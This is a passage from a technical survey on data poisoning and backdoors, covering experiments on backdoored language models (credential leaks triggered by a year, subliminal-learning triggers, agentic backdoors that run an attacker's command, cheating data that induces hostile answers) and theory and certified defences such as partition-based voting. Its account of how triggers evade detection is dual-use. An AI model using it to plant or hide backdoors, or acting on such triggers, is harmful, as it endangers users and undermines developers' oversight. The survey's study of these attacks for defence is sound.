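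The threshold is not sharp either. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four training runs that differed only in their random seed produced models that responded to the trigger 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7% of the time. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have told from the loss which models had learned the backdoor.

Clean data did have a large effect on how well the backdoor was hidden. The next table covers the 63 runs that installed it.

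| Clean examples | Runs with an installed backdoor | Runs that leaked on at most 2% of untriggered requests | Median leak rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With little clean data, the model learned to leak credentials on almost every request, which anyone monitoring its commands would notice. Adding more clean data made it leak them only in 2026, so the backdoor still endangered the user and was harder to discover.

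### Does theory predict a constant count?

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation of why poisoning a small share of the data is enough to plant a backdoor. They consider two classes of Gaussian data. The attacker takes a share η of one class, shifts those examples by a distance s in a fixed direction, and gives them the other class's label. The shift is the trigger, and s is its strength. They calculate how large s must be for the trigger to work at a given η.

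In a linear model, poisoning a fraction η of the training data with a trigger of size s changes the weight in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to η·s. The trigger also shifts a test input by s, so the input's score changes by an amount roughly proportional to η·s². If adding clean data reduces η to a hundredth of its original value, the trigger must be ten times larger to have the same effect.

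Neural networks can also learn new features, which are combinations of the inputs that are useful for the task. To model this, Seddik and Seddik add one squared term to the linear model and assume that training aligns it with the trigger. The poison gives this term a weight proportional to η·s², and the term is about s² on a triggered input. The score therefore changes by about η·s⁴, so if η is a hundred times smaller, a trigger only about 3.2 times stronger produces the same change.

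The formulas give the following strengths for a trigger that works 90% of the time, when accuracy on clean data is 93%. The unit is σ, the standard deviation of clean inputs in the trigger's direction.

| Poisoned share of the class (η) | Linear model | Model with a learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25σ | 6.0σ |
| 0.05% | 112σ | 12.6σ |
| 0.0025% | 501σ | 26.6σ |

From each row to the next, the poisoned share falls 20-fold, and the trigger must be about 4.5 times stronger for the linear model and about 2.1 times stronger for the model with a learned feature. Tests on artificial data modelled on three image datasets gave exponents close to the predicted ones, and a neural network also needed a weaker trigger when its features could change during training.

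Seddik and Seddik present this as a theoretical counterpart to the finding of Souly and colleagues, but it does not predict that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough. If an attacker plants a fixed number of examples and the dataset grows 20-fold, η falls 20-fold, and under the theory the attacker needs a stronger trigger. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger and saw no loss of effect. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so the number of examples does not appear in it, and it cannot explain why 100 documents failed and 250 worked. It explains only why dilution weakens an attack less than a linear model would suggest.

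The role of σ brings the theory closer to the experiments. The required strength is proportional to σ, so if clean inputs hardly vary in the trigger's direction, even a weak trigger is many σ strong. A string that never occurs in clean text is an extreme case, and its strength could exceed the requirement at every dataset size that Souly and colleagues tested. This agrees with the idea that a backdoor resists dilution because clean data contain no evidence about the trigger. (Seddik and Seddik's commentary describes directions with high variance as the cheaper ones for an attacker, which contradicts their formula.)

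Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, also find that triggers work best in directions where clean data vary least. But they show that strengthening the trigger in the training data can weaken the attack if the attacker can't use an equally strong trigger on the finished model. For example, a trigger on a real road sign is limited by the size of the sticker, but the attacker can make it as strong as they like in the training data.

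An attacker can't always compensate for a smaller share of poisoned data by making the training trigger stronger. Suppose the model must add 1 to the score of each poisoned training example to fit its false label. If the training trigger has strength 1, the model needs a weight of 1 on the trigger, but if it has strength 10, a weight of 0.1 is enough. Once the model is in use, a trigger of strength 0.5 would then add 0.5 to the score in the first case but only 0.05 in the second. A very weak training trigger also fails, because the model hardly learns it, so the attack works best at an intermediate strength. Flynn and colleagues proved this for linear models with about as many parameters as examples, and observed it in an image-recognition network with 5% of its data poisoned.

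### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

So far, adding clean data has had little effect on whether a model learns a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a model learned a backdoor only after they added clean data.

The main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that another copy of it generated, even though the data have no visible connection to the trait. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, to answer everything in German. They then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, which produced 5,000 examples containing only numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these examples and asked it ordinary questions, some mentioning Michael. It never answered in German.

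Next, they added number lists that the original model had generated without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. As the number of these clean examples grew to 100,000, the share of German answers to questions mentioning Michael rose from 0% to 72%. It stayed at 0% for questions that mentioned other people or nobody. For Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, the share for questions mentioning Michael rose from 0% to 98.7%.

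Adding clean data also lengthens training, so Clarke and colleagues trained a model on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took. The model still gave no German answers. Training on 20 times as many poisoned examples without clean data produced German answers at most 4% of the time. When they removed the names from all examples, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tested, including some where the rate of German answers had been over 90%.

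The poison took effect only when some of the clean data resembled it. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instruction data, the model gave no German answers. Replacing half the lists lowered the rate of German answers from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on where the instruction answers came from.

The models also needed enough poisoned examples to learn the backdoor, even with plenty of clean data. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 alongside 100,000 clean ones, and Gemma needed a few thousand in a training set of 30,000. In a set of fixed size, each additional clean example replaces a poisoned one. For Qwen3-8B with a training set of 30,000, the rate was 0% when all the examples were clean, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and was 0% again when all were poisoned.

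The effect does not depend on subliminal learning. In three other experiments, the poisoned examples were visible in the data:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured, with the trigger present | Poison alone | With similar clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 requests from "Michael" for a bird's name, answered with names no longer in use | Qwen3-8B writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
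| Answers that cheat on simple tasks, under an instruction to do whatever passes the grading | Qwen3-8B gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | A small classifier reads other digits with the patch as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the experiment with cheating answers, every training set had 970 examples, so additional training can't explain the rise. Without fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time. Some loosely related clean data also had a small effect. General instructions raised the rate to 9.7%, while with mathematics problems it was 6.0%, slightly below the rate for poison alone.

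In the digit experiment, the classifier nearly always labelled patched images of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 7, with or without added clean data, so the poison alone was enough to create a backdoor for those digits. Adding clean images of the same digits extended the backdoor to patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the attacker had never poisoned. When the same number of clean images showed 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead, the classifier labelled only 6.2% of patched images of those digits as 7.

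### How clean examples single out the trigger

Every poisoned number list contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael), so these examples alone don't show whether German goes with the task or the name. Clean lists contain the task without German, which makes the name the better explanation.

Clarke and colleagues express this as a ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalising large weights. Let w_task and w_trigger be the amounts of German that the model associates with the task and with the name, on a scale from 0 to 1. There are n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples. Training minimises

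n_p·(1 − w_task − w_trigger)² + (a + n_c)·w_task² + c·w_trigger².

The first term pushes the two weights to add up to 1 on poisoned examples. Clean examples push w_task towards 0. The constants a and c are the penalties for changing the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task takes up most of the prompt and the name is a single word, so the model can fit the poison with a smaller change by linking German to the task. The solution for the trigger is

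w_trigger = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)).

With a = 1, c = 30 and 100 poisoned examples, the weights are as follows. (The paper uses a = 50 and c = 1,500, but only the ratios between the numbers matter.)

| Clean examples | Linked to the task | Linked to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 3% |
| 20 | 52% | 37% |
| 200 | 10% | 69% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 76% |

An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the model answers it in German only to the extent that it has linked German to the name. Without clean data, the model learns to associate German with number lists, so it gives almost no German answers when tested on ordinary questions.

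The formula also explains why an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. With unlimited clean data, w_trigger approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 77% for 100 poisoned examples, 25% for 10 and 3% for 1. Clean examples that only partly resemble the poisoned ones have less effect. If they are a tenth as relevant, 200 of them have the effect of 20. If they are unrelated, w_trigger stays at 3%.

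This account also fits the credential-leaking model. Its test requests were the same kind of task it was trained on, so a behaviour linked to the task appeared on every request. With 795 clean examples, the typical model with an installed backdoor leaked credentials on 94% of requests without the trigger. With 3,181, it had linked the leak to the year, so the same process that made the German backdoor stronger made this one better hidden.

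It may also explain why Souly and colleagues did not see the effect strengthen. Their models always had examples without the trigger for contrast, because pretraining data consist almost entirely of such text and the fine-tuning sets always included one refusal without the trigger for each poisoned example.

But the regression does not explain all of the results. Under the formula, training on poisoned examples alone cannot raise w_trigger above a/(a + c), or about 3% here. Yet Gemma learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned examples without any clean data. The formula also implies that adding clean data never weakens the backdoor, but in the experiments the rate fell again once batches averaged less than one poisoned example.

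That second failure makes the result hard to apply to pretraining. The largest run by Souly and colleagues had one poisoned document per billion tokens, so nearly all batches must have contained none, and the backdoor still worked. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. They used language models with 4 or 8 billion parameters and, in nearly all runs, trained only a small set of added parameters. Still, a developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could find nothing wrong and then create a backdoor by mixing it with clean data of the same kind.

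### When clean data do dilute the poison

If a backdoor resists dilution because clean data lack the trigger, an attack without a trigger should be easier to dilute. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied such an attack in *Phantom Transfer*. They instructed a model to love Catholicism and had it give short answers to everyday questions, then removed every answer with a detectable reference to Catholicism. Models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still named Catholicism as a favourite much more often than before fine-tuning.

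The effect of this attack depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which is also 40% poisoned. No trigger distinguished the poisoned answers from the clean ones, so both kinds influenced the fine-tuned model's behaviour on every question. A developer could therefore weaken this attack by adding enough clean data from a trusted source. Draganov and colleagues also tested a version with a trigger, but they always used equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, so those results can't show whether the number or the share matters when there is a trigger.

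Dilution worked even better in an earlier study of subliminal learning cited by Clarke and colleagues. That study also used no trigger, and replacing a quarter of the data with output from an unbiased model nearly eliminated the effect.

However, a trigger doesn't guarantee that an attack will work with a small share of poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues also mention an attack on preference data, in which people mark which of two answers is better. It used a trigger but failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. Developers often use preference data to train a second model that scores answers, and then train the language model to earn high scores. A weak backdoor in the scoring model may not carry over to the language model, though the studies here don't test that explanation.

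### Clean training after the poison

In the experiments above, the poisoned examples were mostly mixed with clean ones throughout training. Developers usually train a language model on web text first and then on more carefully selected data. An attacker who can poison only the web text needs a backdoor that survives this later training.

Souly and colleagues trained a model until the backdoor that switches from English to German worked almost every time, then continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, although the clean text gave the model no direct evidence about the trigger, as one would expect if updates on other data gradually overwrite what the model has learned. How fast it weakened depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but not in a simple way. In one case, the success rate fell faster at first than in another but was higher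 after 3,000 steps.

That test covered only pretraining, without instruction tuning or any other later stage. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested later stages too in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and complete tasks on a computer's command line. The backdoor made the finished model run a program from the attacker's server. The trigger was a rare string in one version and an ordinary file path containing a company's name in the other.

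Each model had 32 attempts at every test request, which counted as a success if at least one attempt contained the attacker's command. With the file path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 92.0% after instruction training, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end of training, so later clean training had practically no effect on this backdoor. Without the trigger, the models never produced the command in a standard test of command-line tasks, and they did as well on ordinary tests as models trained without poison.

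Larger models were more vulnerable. The table shows the success rates at the end of training.

| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same poisoned share, so the difference comes from model size. This makes it more likely that model size also offset some of the dilution by clean data in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs.

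The wording of the poisoned documents mattered as much as their number. When the trigger was the file path, writing the documents differently reduced the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model from 92.7% to 3.2%, with the same share of the data poisoned.

Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison for the rare-string trigger, training one model at each level. The final success rate was 20.0% with 0.1% of the data poisoned, 0.8% with 0.01% and 1.4% with 0.0005%. They attribute the small rise at the end to chance. The dataset stayed the same size, so the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, and we can't tell from these runs which of them mattered. Even 0.0005% was 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish, yet the attack succeeded on only about one request in 70, with 32 attempts at each. An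 attacker who wants a specific command to survive all later training may therefore need far more than 250 documents, at least for models of this size.

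## What extra information makes more data useful again?

An error floor exists because two explanations fit the same data. In Kearns and Li's construction at η = 10%, for example, the right and wrong labels of one input, x, are equally common in the training data, and x makes up 11.1% of the clean distribution. More data from the same source would not show which label is right, but one correctly labelled copy of x from a source the adversary can't alter would. If the developer has 50 clean examples from such a source, the probability that at least one is a copy of x is 99.7%. A record of who supplied each example can also help distinguish the two explanations, and clean unlabelled inputs help against some attacks.

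### A small trusted sample

Sometimes a trusted sample makes the untrusted data unnecessary. The coin in the earlier examples lands heads 45% of the time, and the adversary made heads look more common by replacing 10% of the record. About 270 trusted tosses alone would show the correct majority 95% of the time. Untrusted data are more useful when the problem requires more data than the trusted sample contains.

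Suppose each example contains many measurements, the learner must estimate their averages, and an adversary has planted half the examples. If the planted half is a copy of the clean distribution shifted by some distance, nothing in the data shows which half is real. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gave efficient algorithms for list-decodable learning, in which the learner may return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate.

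The list can stay short even when most of the data are bad, because each candidate needs a cluster of examples to support it. If 10% of the examples are clean, the true average has a cluster with 10% of the data, and there can be at most ten separate clusters of that size. Planted examples near the clean ones hardly shift the average, and distant ones form separate clusters. If a fraction 1 − η of the data is clean, the list has on the order of 1/(1 − η) candidates. If the clean measurements also have a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction, one candidate lies within about √(ln(2/(1 − η))/(1 − η)) of the true average. At η = 90%, this bound is 5.5, ignoring constants, and it doesn't shrink as the number of measurements grows.

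Charikar and colleagues also introduced semi-verified learning, in which the learner uses a few trusted examples to pick from the list. The learner needs on the order of ln m trusted examples to choose among m candidates, because the chance that a wrong candidate fits them better than the right one falls exponentially with the number of trusted examples. With 10,000 measurements per example, a trusted example typically lies 100 standard deviations from the true average. But it varies by only about one standard deviation along the line joining two candidates, so a few trusted examples are enough to distinguish candidates that are far apart. Without the list, the learner would have to average about 330 trusted examples to come within 5.5 standard deviations of the true average.

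We can also turn a method that needs trusted examples into one that needs none but returns a list of candidate answers. If three trusted examples are enough to solve a problem, a learner without any can run the method on random triples of untrusted examples and list the results. When 10% of the data are clean, about one triple in 1,000 is entirely clean, so a few thousand triples will almost certainly yield at least one good answer.

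An error of 5.5 standard deviations is still large. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) showed that for Gaussian data a longer list can reduce the error to any ε. The list needs about exp(ln²(1/(1 − η))/ε²) candidates, and choosing from L candidates takes about (ln L)/ε² trusted examples. Neither number depends on how many measurements each example contains. For η = 75% and ε = 0.5, ignoring constants, the list has about 2,200 candidates and the learner needs 31 trusted examples. With 10,000 measurements per example, a learner using only trusted data would need 40,000 examples. But the number of untrusted examples that their algorithm needs grows exponentially with the length of the list, so even a list of 2,200 candidates requires far too many to be practical. The best way to combine a small trusted sample with a large untrusted one is still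 an open question.

For linear classification, the general bound of Charikar and colleagues is too weak to be useful. Klivans and colleagues' algorithm for heavy contamination returns one classifier instead of a list, but it works only if the clean distribution of inputs is known.

### What a trusted sample leaves out

A trusted sample can help a learner choose between conflicting predictions only for inputs it contains, or for inputs whose labels the learner can infer from it. This makes it weak against backdoors. If one clean document in a billion contains the trigger, a trusted sample of a million documents has about a 0.1% chance of containing it. If the sample lacks the trigger, a normal model and a backdoored one would perform equally well on it, and the developer would have no reason to prefer the normal one.

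Someone also has to certify that the sample is clean. A developer building a photograph classifier could take and label a few thousand photographs in-house, but nobody has a clean copy of the web to sample for a language model. Reviewers could read documents from a crawl and keep the ones that seem sound, but this selects for documents that look harmless. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, the training answers that made models favour Catholicism contained no detectable reference to it, so careful reviewers would probably have approved them.

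Trusted inputs without labels are easier to collect than labelled examples because no one has to determine the right answers. A learner can use them in place of knowledge of the clean distribution, which lowers a randomised classifier's error floor under nasty noise from 3η/2 to η. Blanc estimates that this takes on the order of d/ε⁴ unlabelled inputs, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. For d = 10 and ε = 10%, that is about 100,000 unlabelled inputs, compared with about 1,000 labelled examples.

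The adversary must also be unable to influence the unlabelled inputs. A spam filter's operator, for instance, has plenty of unlabelled email, but spammers wrote much of it and can change what they send.

### Many examples from each source

Data often arrive in groups, such as the words typed on one phone or the records of one hospital. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, studied what a learner gains from knowing these groups. Each source supplies a batch of k examples, and an adversary controls a share η of the batches and can fill them with anything. The learner wants to estimate the probability of each possible value, for instance of each word that might follow a given phrase. With unlimited batches, the lowest achievable error is of order

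η/√k.

At η = 10% and k = 100, this is 1%, a tenth of its value for single examples.

Coin tosses show where the √k comes from. In clean batches of 100 tosses from a fair coin, the share of heads typically varies by five percentage points. A planted batch with 100 heads is conspicuous, and the median batch hardly moves however extreme the planted ones are. To do damage the adversary has to shift that median, and it can shift it only by a fraction of the ordinary variation between batches, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. For Huber contamination of whole batches at η = 10%, the floors are approximately:

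| Tosses per batch (k) | Typical variation between clean batches | Error floor for the probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.07 points |

Larger batches also make two explanations easier to tell apart. To make a coin with 45% heads indistinguishable from one with 50.5%, an adversary has to control about 5% of single tosses but about 30% of batches of 100. In the earlier example, replacing 10% of the tosses with heads misled the learner. If the adversary instead replaced 10% of the batches of 100 with all heads, the median batch would have about 45.7% heads, and a learner that went by the median would correctly choose tails.

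More batches bring the learner's error closer to the floor but do not lower the floor. If the adversary controls the same share of sources either way, a developer who can collect a million examples is therefore safer with 10,000 sources that supply 100 each than with a million that supply one each.

Qiao and Valiant's proof that their method achieves the optimal order of error covers only η below 1/900, and the method's running time grows exponentially with the number of possible values. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) was one of several papers that sought an efficient method. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) treats each batch as one person's data and aims for an error of order η·√(ln(1/η)/k), which is 1.5% in the same example.

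### When error can vanish

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to classification. It proved that excess error can fall to zero as each source supplies more examples, even if an adversary permanently controls a fixed share of the sources. The learner must know which source supplied each example, fewer than half the sources may be corrupt, and the honest sources must all draw independent examples from the same clean distribution.

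Their learner compares every pair of sources. For each classifier in the class, it calculates the difference between the classifier's error rates on the two datasets, then takes the largest difference as the distance between the sources. It keeps a source if this distance is below a threshold for at least half of the other sources, then runs ERM on the sources it has kept. Honest sources pass because each classifier's error rates on them converge as they supply more data. A corrupt source may also pass, but only if it is close to some honest one, so it can't make any classifier look much better or worse than it is. The learner doesn't need to know η.

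For N sources with k examples each, the excess error is of order

√(d/((1 − η)·N·k)) + η·√(d/k),

up to logarithmic factors, if the adversary has to choose its sources before seeing the data. The left-hand term is the ordinary error from learning on all the clean data, and the right-hand term is the cost of the poisoning. With d = 10 and η = 10%, and ignoring constants, the formula gives:

| Sources (N) | Examples from each (k) | Error from limited clean data | Error from poisoning |
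|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.05% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The last two rows use the same amount of data, but the damage from poisoning falls only when each source provides a larger dataset. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that, for any learner and any number of sources, some adversary can force an error of η/(8k) with probability above 1/20. If the adversary controls a fixed number of sources instead of a fixed share, the share η shrinks as honest sources join, and the learner's error falls at the same rate as it would without an adversary.

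If the adversary chooses which sources to corrupt after seeing all the data, the known bound replaces η with its fourth root, which raises that term from 10% to 56% here. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that this increase comes from their proof method rather than a real difference.

Pooling the data removes the advantage. Suppose there are 100 sources with 1,000 examples each, ten of them corrupt, and x again makes up 11.1% of the clean distribution. Each honest source supplies about 111 correctly labelled copies of x, for a total of about 10,000. The corrupt sources supply only mislabelled copies of x, also 10,000 in total. The labels of x are therefore tied in the pooled dataset, even though 90 sources give the correct label and only ten give the wrong one. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that a learner that merges the datasets first, however robust its training method, can't guarantee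 an error below η/(8(1 − η)), or 1.4% at η = 10%, no matter how much data it has.

### When most sources are bad

If corrupt sources outnumber honest ones, agreement between sources favours the adversary, and the learner must again either output a list of candidate answers or use a trusted sample. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) combines small batches with list-decodable learning for regression.

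Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, combined source labels with a trusted sample and found that a very small honest minority can be enough. In their model, each reviewer answers yes-or-no questions about r items picked at random. For r = 10 there are 1,024 possible answer patterns. If more than 1/1,024 of reviewers are honest and always right, the correct pattern for any ten items makes up more than 1/1,024 of the answers. At least one other pattern must then make up less, and the learner can rule it out. Doing this for every set of ten items leaves only a few groups of similar solutions, and trusted answers to some of the questions show which group is right. If the honest share is exactly 1/1,024, dishonest reviewers can make all the patterns equally common, and the dataset contains no information.

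Ignoring constants, the learner needs about 700 trusted answers for 95% of its inferred answers to be correct with 99% confidence, whether there are a thousand items or a million. However, the number of reviewers must exceed the number of items raised to the power r, which means more than 10³⁰ reviewers for a thousand items and r = 10. The result shows how much information grouping can preserve, but collecting data this way is impractical.

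### Knowing the source is not knowing the truth

Provenance, the record of where an example came from, is useful in these theorems because it lets the learner compare sources. It doesn't show that any example is correct. A cryptographic hash can confirm that an image is the one the dataset's creators downloaded, but the image or its caption may have been wrong from the start. A trusted label gives direct evidence about the right answer, even if the developer no longer knows who supplied the input.

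In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested how far agreement between sources can protect a language model. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each source's dataset. The copies then jointly rewrote the training answers one token at a time. One rule scored each possible next token by the lowest probability any copy gave it. If one copy gives a token 90% and another gives it 0.1%, the score is 0.1%, whereas averaging would give about 45%. Finally, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on the rewritten answers.

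In one test, two datasets taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but each also taught it to begin with a different unwanted word. The final model added the joke to 94% of 320 answers and never used either word. In a second test, all four datasets taught the model to recognise what a user was asking for, and up to three also contained bad medical advice. Narang and colleagues used a rule under which the final model departs from the original only when all the copies change in the same direction. The final models gave bad medical advice in 2.5–5% of their answers to medical questions, and their accuracy on the intended task rose from 66% to about 87%. Models trained on the pooled data gave bad medical advice more often.

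Requiring all the datasets to agree can remove useful behavior. When one of four datasets didn't teach the joke, the copies' combined answers never included one. Accepting what any three of the four supported restored it in 104 of 128 answers. But agreement among three sources doesn't distinguish useful behavior from harmful behavior. In the medical test, the same relaxation let through 1 bad answer out of 80 with one bad dataset, 13 with two and 36 with three.

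The medical test was also easier than a real attack because the copies trained on bad advice differed only in their random seed, and the attacker did not adapt to the rule. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that independently collected datasets may not differ enough for the method to work.

### Can web data meet these conditions?

The guarantees for grouped data assume that an adversary can't cheaply create more sources. An attacker with ten of 100 sources controls 10% of them, but if it registers 80 more, it controls half of the 180, and the guarantee of Konstantinov and colleagues no longer applies. Domains and accounts are cheap on the web, and a developer can't tell from a crawl that 90 websites have one owner. The developer would need evidence of independence from outside the data, such as contracts or verified identities.

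Honest websites also carry other people's text, such as the comments that Graf and colleagues studied, so a domain name doesn't identify the author of everything on a page. If an attacker posts the same false claim on thousands of sites, the theory's division of sources into clean and corrupt no longer applies, because each site is slightly corrupt. If every source had the same 1% of planted text, comparing them would reveal nothing because they would all agree, and the learner would face the same error floor as with pooled data.

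The assumption that honest sources share one distribution is even less accurate here. A medical site and a football forum differ far more from each other than a careful poisoner's site needs to differ from either. The learner of Konstantinov and colleagues would therefore either reject honest sites on unusual subjects or need a threshold so loose that many attacks would pass.

Qiao and Valiant's lower bound shows how much such differences raise the minimum error. If honest sources may differ from the target distribution by up to 5%, the minimum error is at least 10% plus η/√(2k), in the same units. At η = 10% and k = 100, poisoning adds only 0.7 percentage points to the 10%, so longer batches hardly help.

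A learner can avoid some of this cost by making a separate estimate for each source. Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, studied this approach. For averages of d Gaussian measurements, where honest sources' averages lie within a distance h of a common centre, the lowest achievable error for an honest source is of order

√(d/(N·k)) + min(h, √(d/k)) + η/√k,

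up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100, N = 1,000, k = 10,000, h = 0.05 and η = 10%, the three terms are 0.003, 0.05 and 0.001. Using only its own data, a source would have an error of about 0.1, so cooperation roughly halves the error, and nearly all of what remains comes from honest differences. If h were 0.1 or more, cooperation would bring no improvement in order of magnitude.

Many methods for this problem multiply the poisoning term by √d, which raises it from 0.001 to 0.01 in this example. Tian and colleagues avoid this factor by applying spectral filtering to the updates that each source proposes, but their result relies on assumptions about the loss that large neural networks do not generally satisfy.

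These conditions are more realistic for data that a developer buys or licenses. A company that orders fine-tuning data for the same task from five vendors knows which vendor supplied each example, can check that the vendors are separate businesses, and can ask each for a large dataset. It must still check whether the vendors collected their data independently, since five vendors that copied the same poisoned website would supply matching poisoned data.

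## How many poisoned examples can practical defences withstand?

A developer who has no trusted sample and doesn't know where the data came from can still train models on separate parts of the data and take a vote among their predictions, which limits targeted attacks in theory. With ordinary neural networks, the vote also gives a certified defence, a training method with a proof that no tampering below a stated size can change a given prediction. The proof doesn't require knowing the clean distribution or the poisoned share.

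### How a vote limits the damage

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the best-known defence of this kind, DPA for short. It has three steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed random seed and a fixed way of ordering the examples.
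3. Run all k models on the new input and return the label with the most votes.

Adding or removing one training example then changes only one part. The other k − 1 models stay the same, so at most one vote changes. This would not hold if the developer assigned examples to parts in order of arrival, because one inserted example could move every later one to a different part.

Suppose there are 100 parts, and 70 models label an image "stop sign" while 30 label it "speed limit". Each change to the training data can move at most one vote from one label to the other, which reduces the lead of 40 by at most two, so 20 changes could produce a tie. DPA breaks ties by a fixed order of the labels. The prediction is therefore safe against 20 changes if "stop sign" comes first in that order, but against only 19 if "speed limit" does.

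Replacing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new example may belong to a different part. A prediction that is safe against 20 changes is therefore safe against 10 replacements.

The certificate also holds when the developer's data are already poisoned. If the vote on the collected data is 70–30 and the attacker made at most 19 changes, clean data would have given the same answer, though that answer may be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

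### The accuracy lost on small parts

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of changes at which half the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
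|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The 448 changes are 0.75% of the digit training set, while the nine changes are only 0.018% of the photograph training set. The vote is right on 70% of photographs, while a good network trained on all 50,000 is right on well over 90%. Photographs are harder to learn from a few examples, so the models trained on small parts of the data disagree more, which lowers both the vote's accuracy and its margin.

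Splitting the training data into more parts allows larger certificates, but leaves each model with less data to learn from. With k parts, the defence can never tolerate more than about k/2 changes. On CIFAR-10, 50 parts are better than 250 against small attacks but worse against larger ones. With 20 changes, 50 parts certify 19% of the test images and 250 parts certify 34%.

These figures allow a different attack for each test image, so the certified percentages are also lower limits on accuracy under indiscriminate poisoning.

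If the attacker can change only labels, the defence loses much less accuracy, because all the models can use features learned from the whole set of images without labels, and only the labels have to be divided among the parts. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of the vote from 44.5% to 89.0%, and the vote withstood 392 changed labels on half the test images.

### Overlapping parts

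*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gets larger certificates from parts of the same size by letting the parts overlap. The method uses each example in d models and trains kd models instead of k. One poisoned example can then affect d of the kd votes, the same fraction as one in k.

This helps because some of those d models would have voted for the wrong label anyway, so the attacker gains nothing by corrupting them. In the 70–30 example, DPA's guarantee assumes that every change corrupts a model that was voting for "stop sign". With overlapping parts, if every group of d models is also split 70–30, each change reduces the lead by the equivalent of 1.4 votes instead of two, so the prediction tolerates 28 changes instead of 19 or 20. Real groups are less even and the attacker can target the most favourable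 ones, so the gain is usually smaller.

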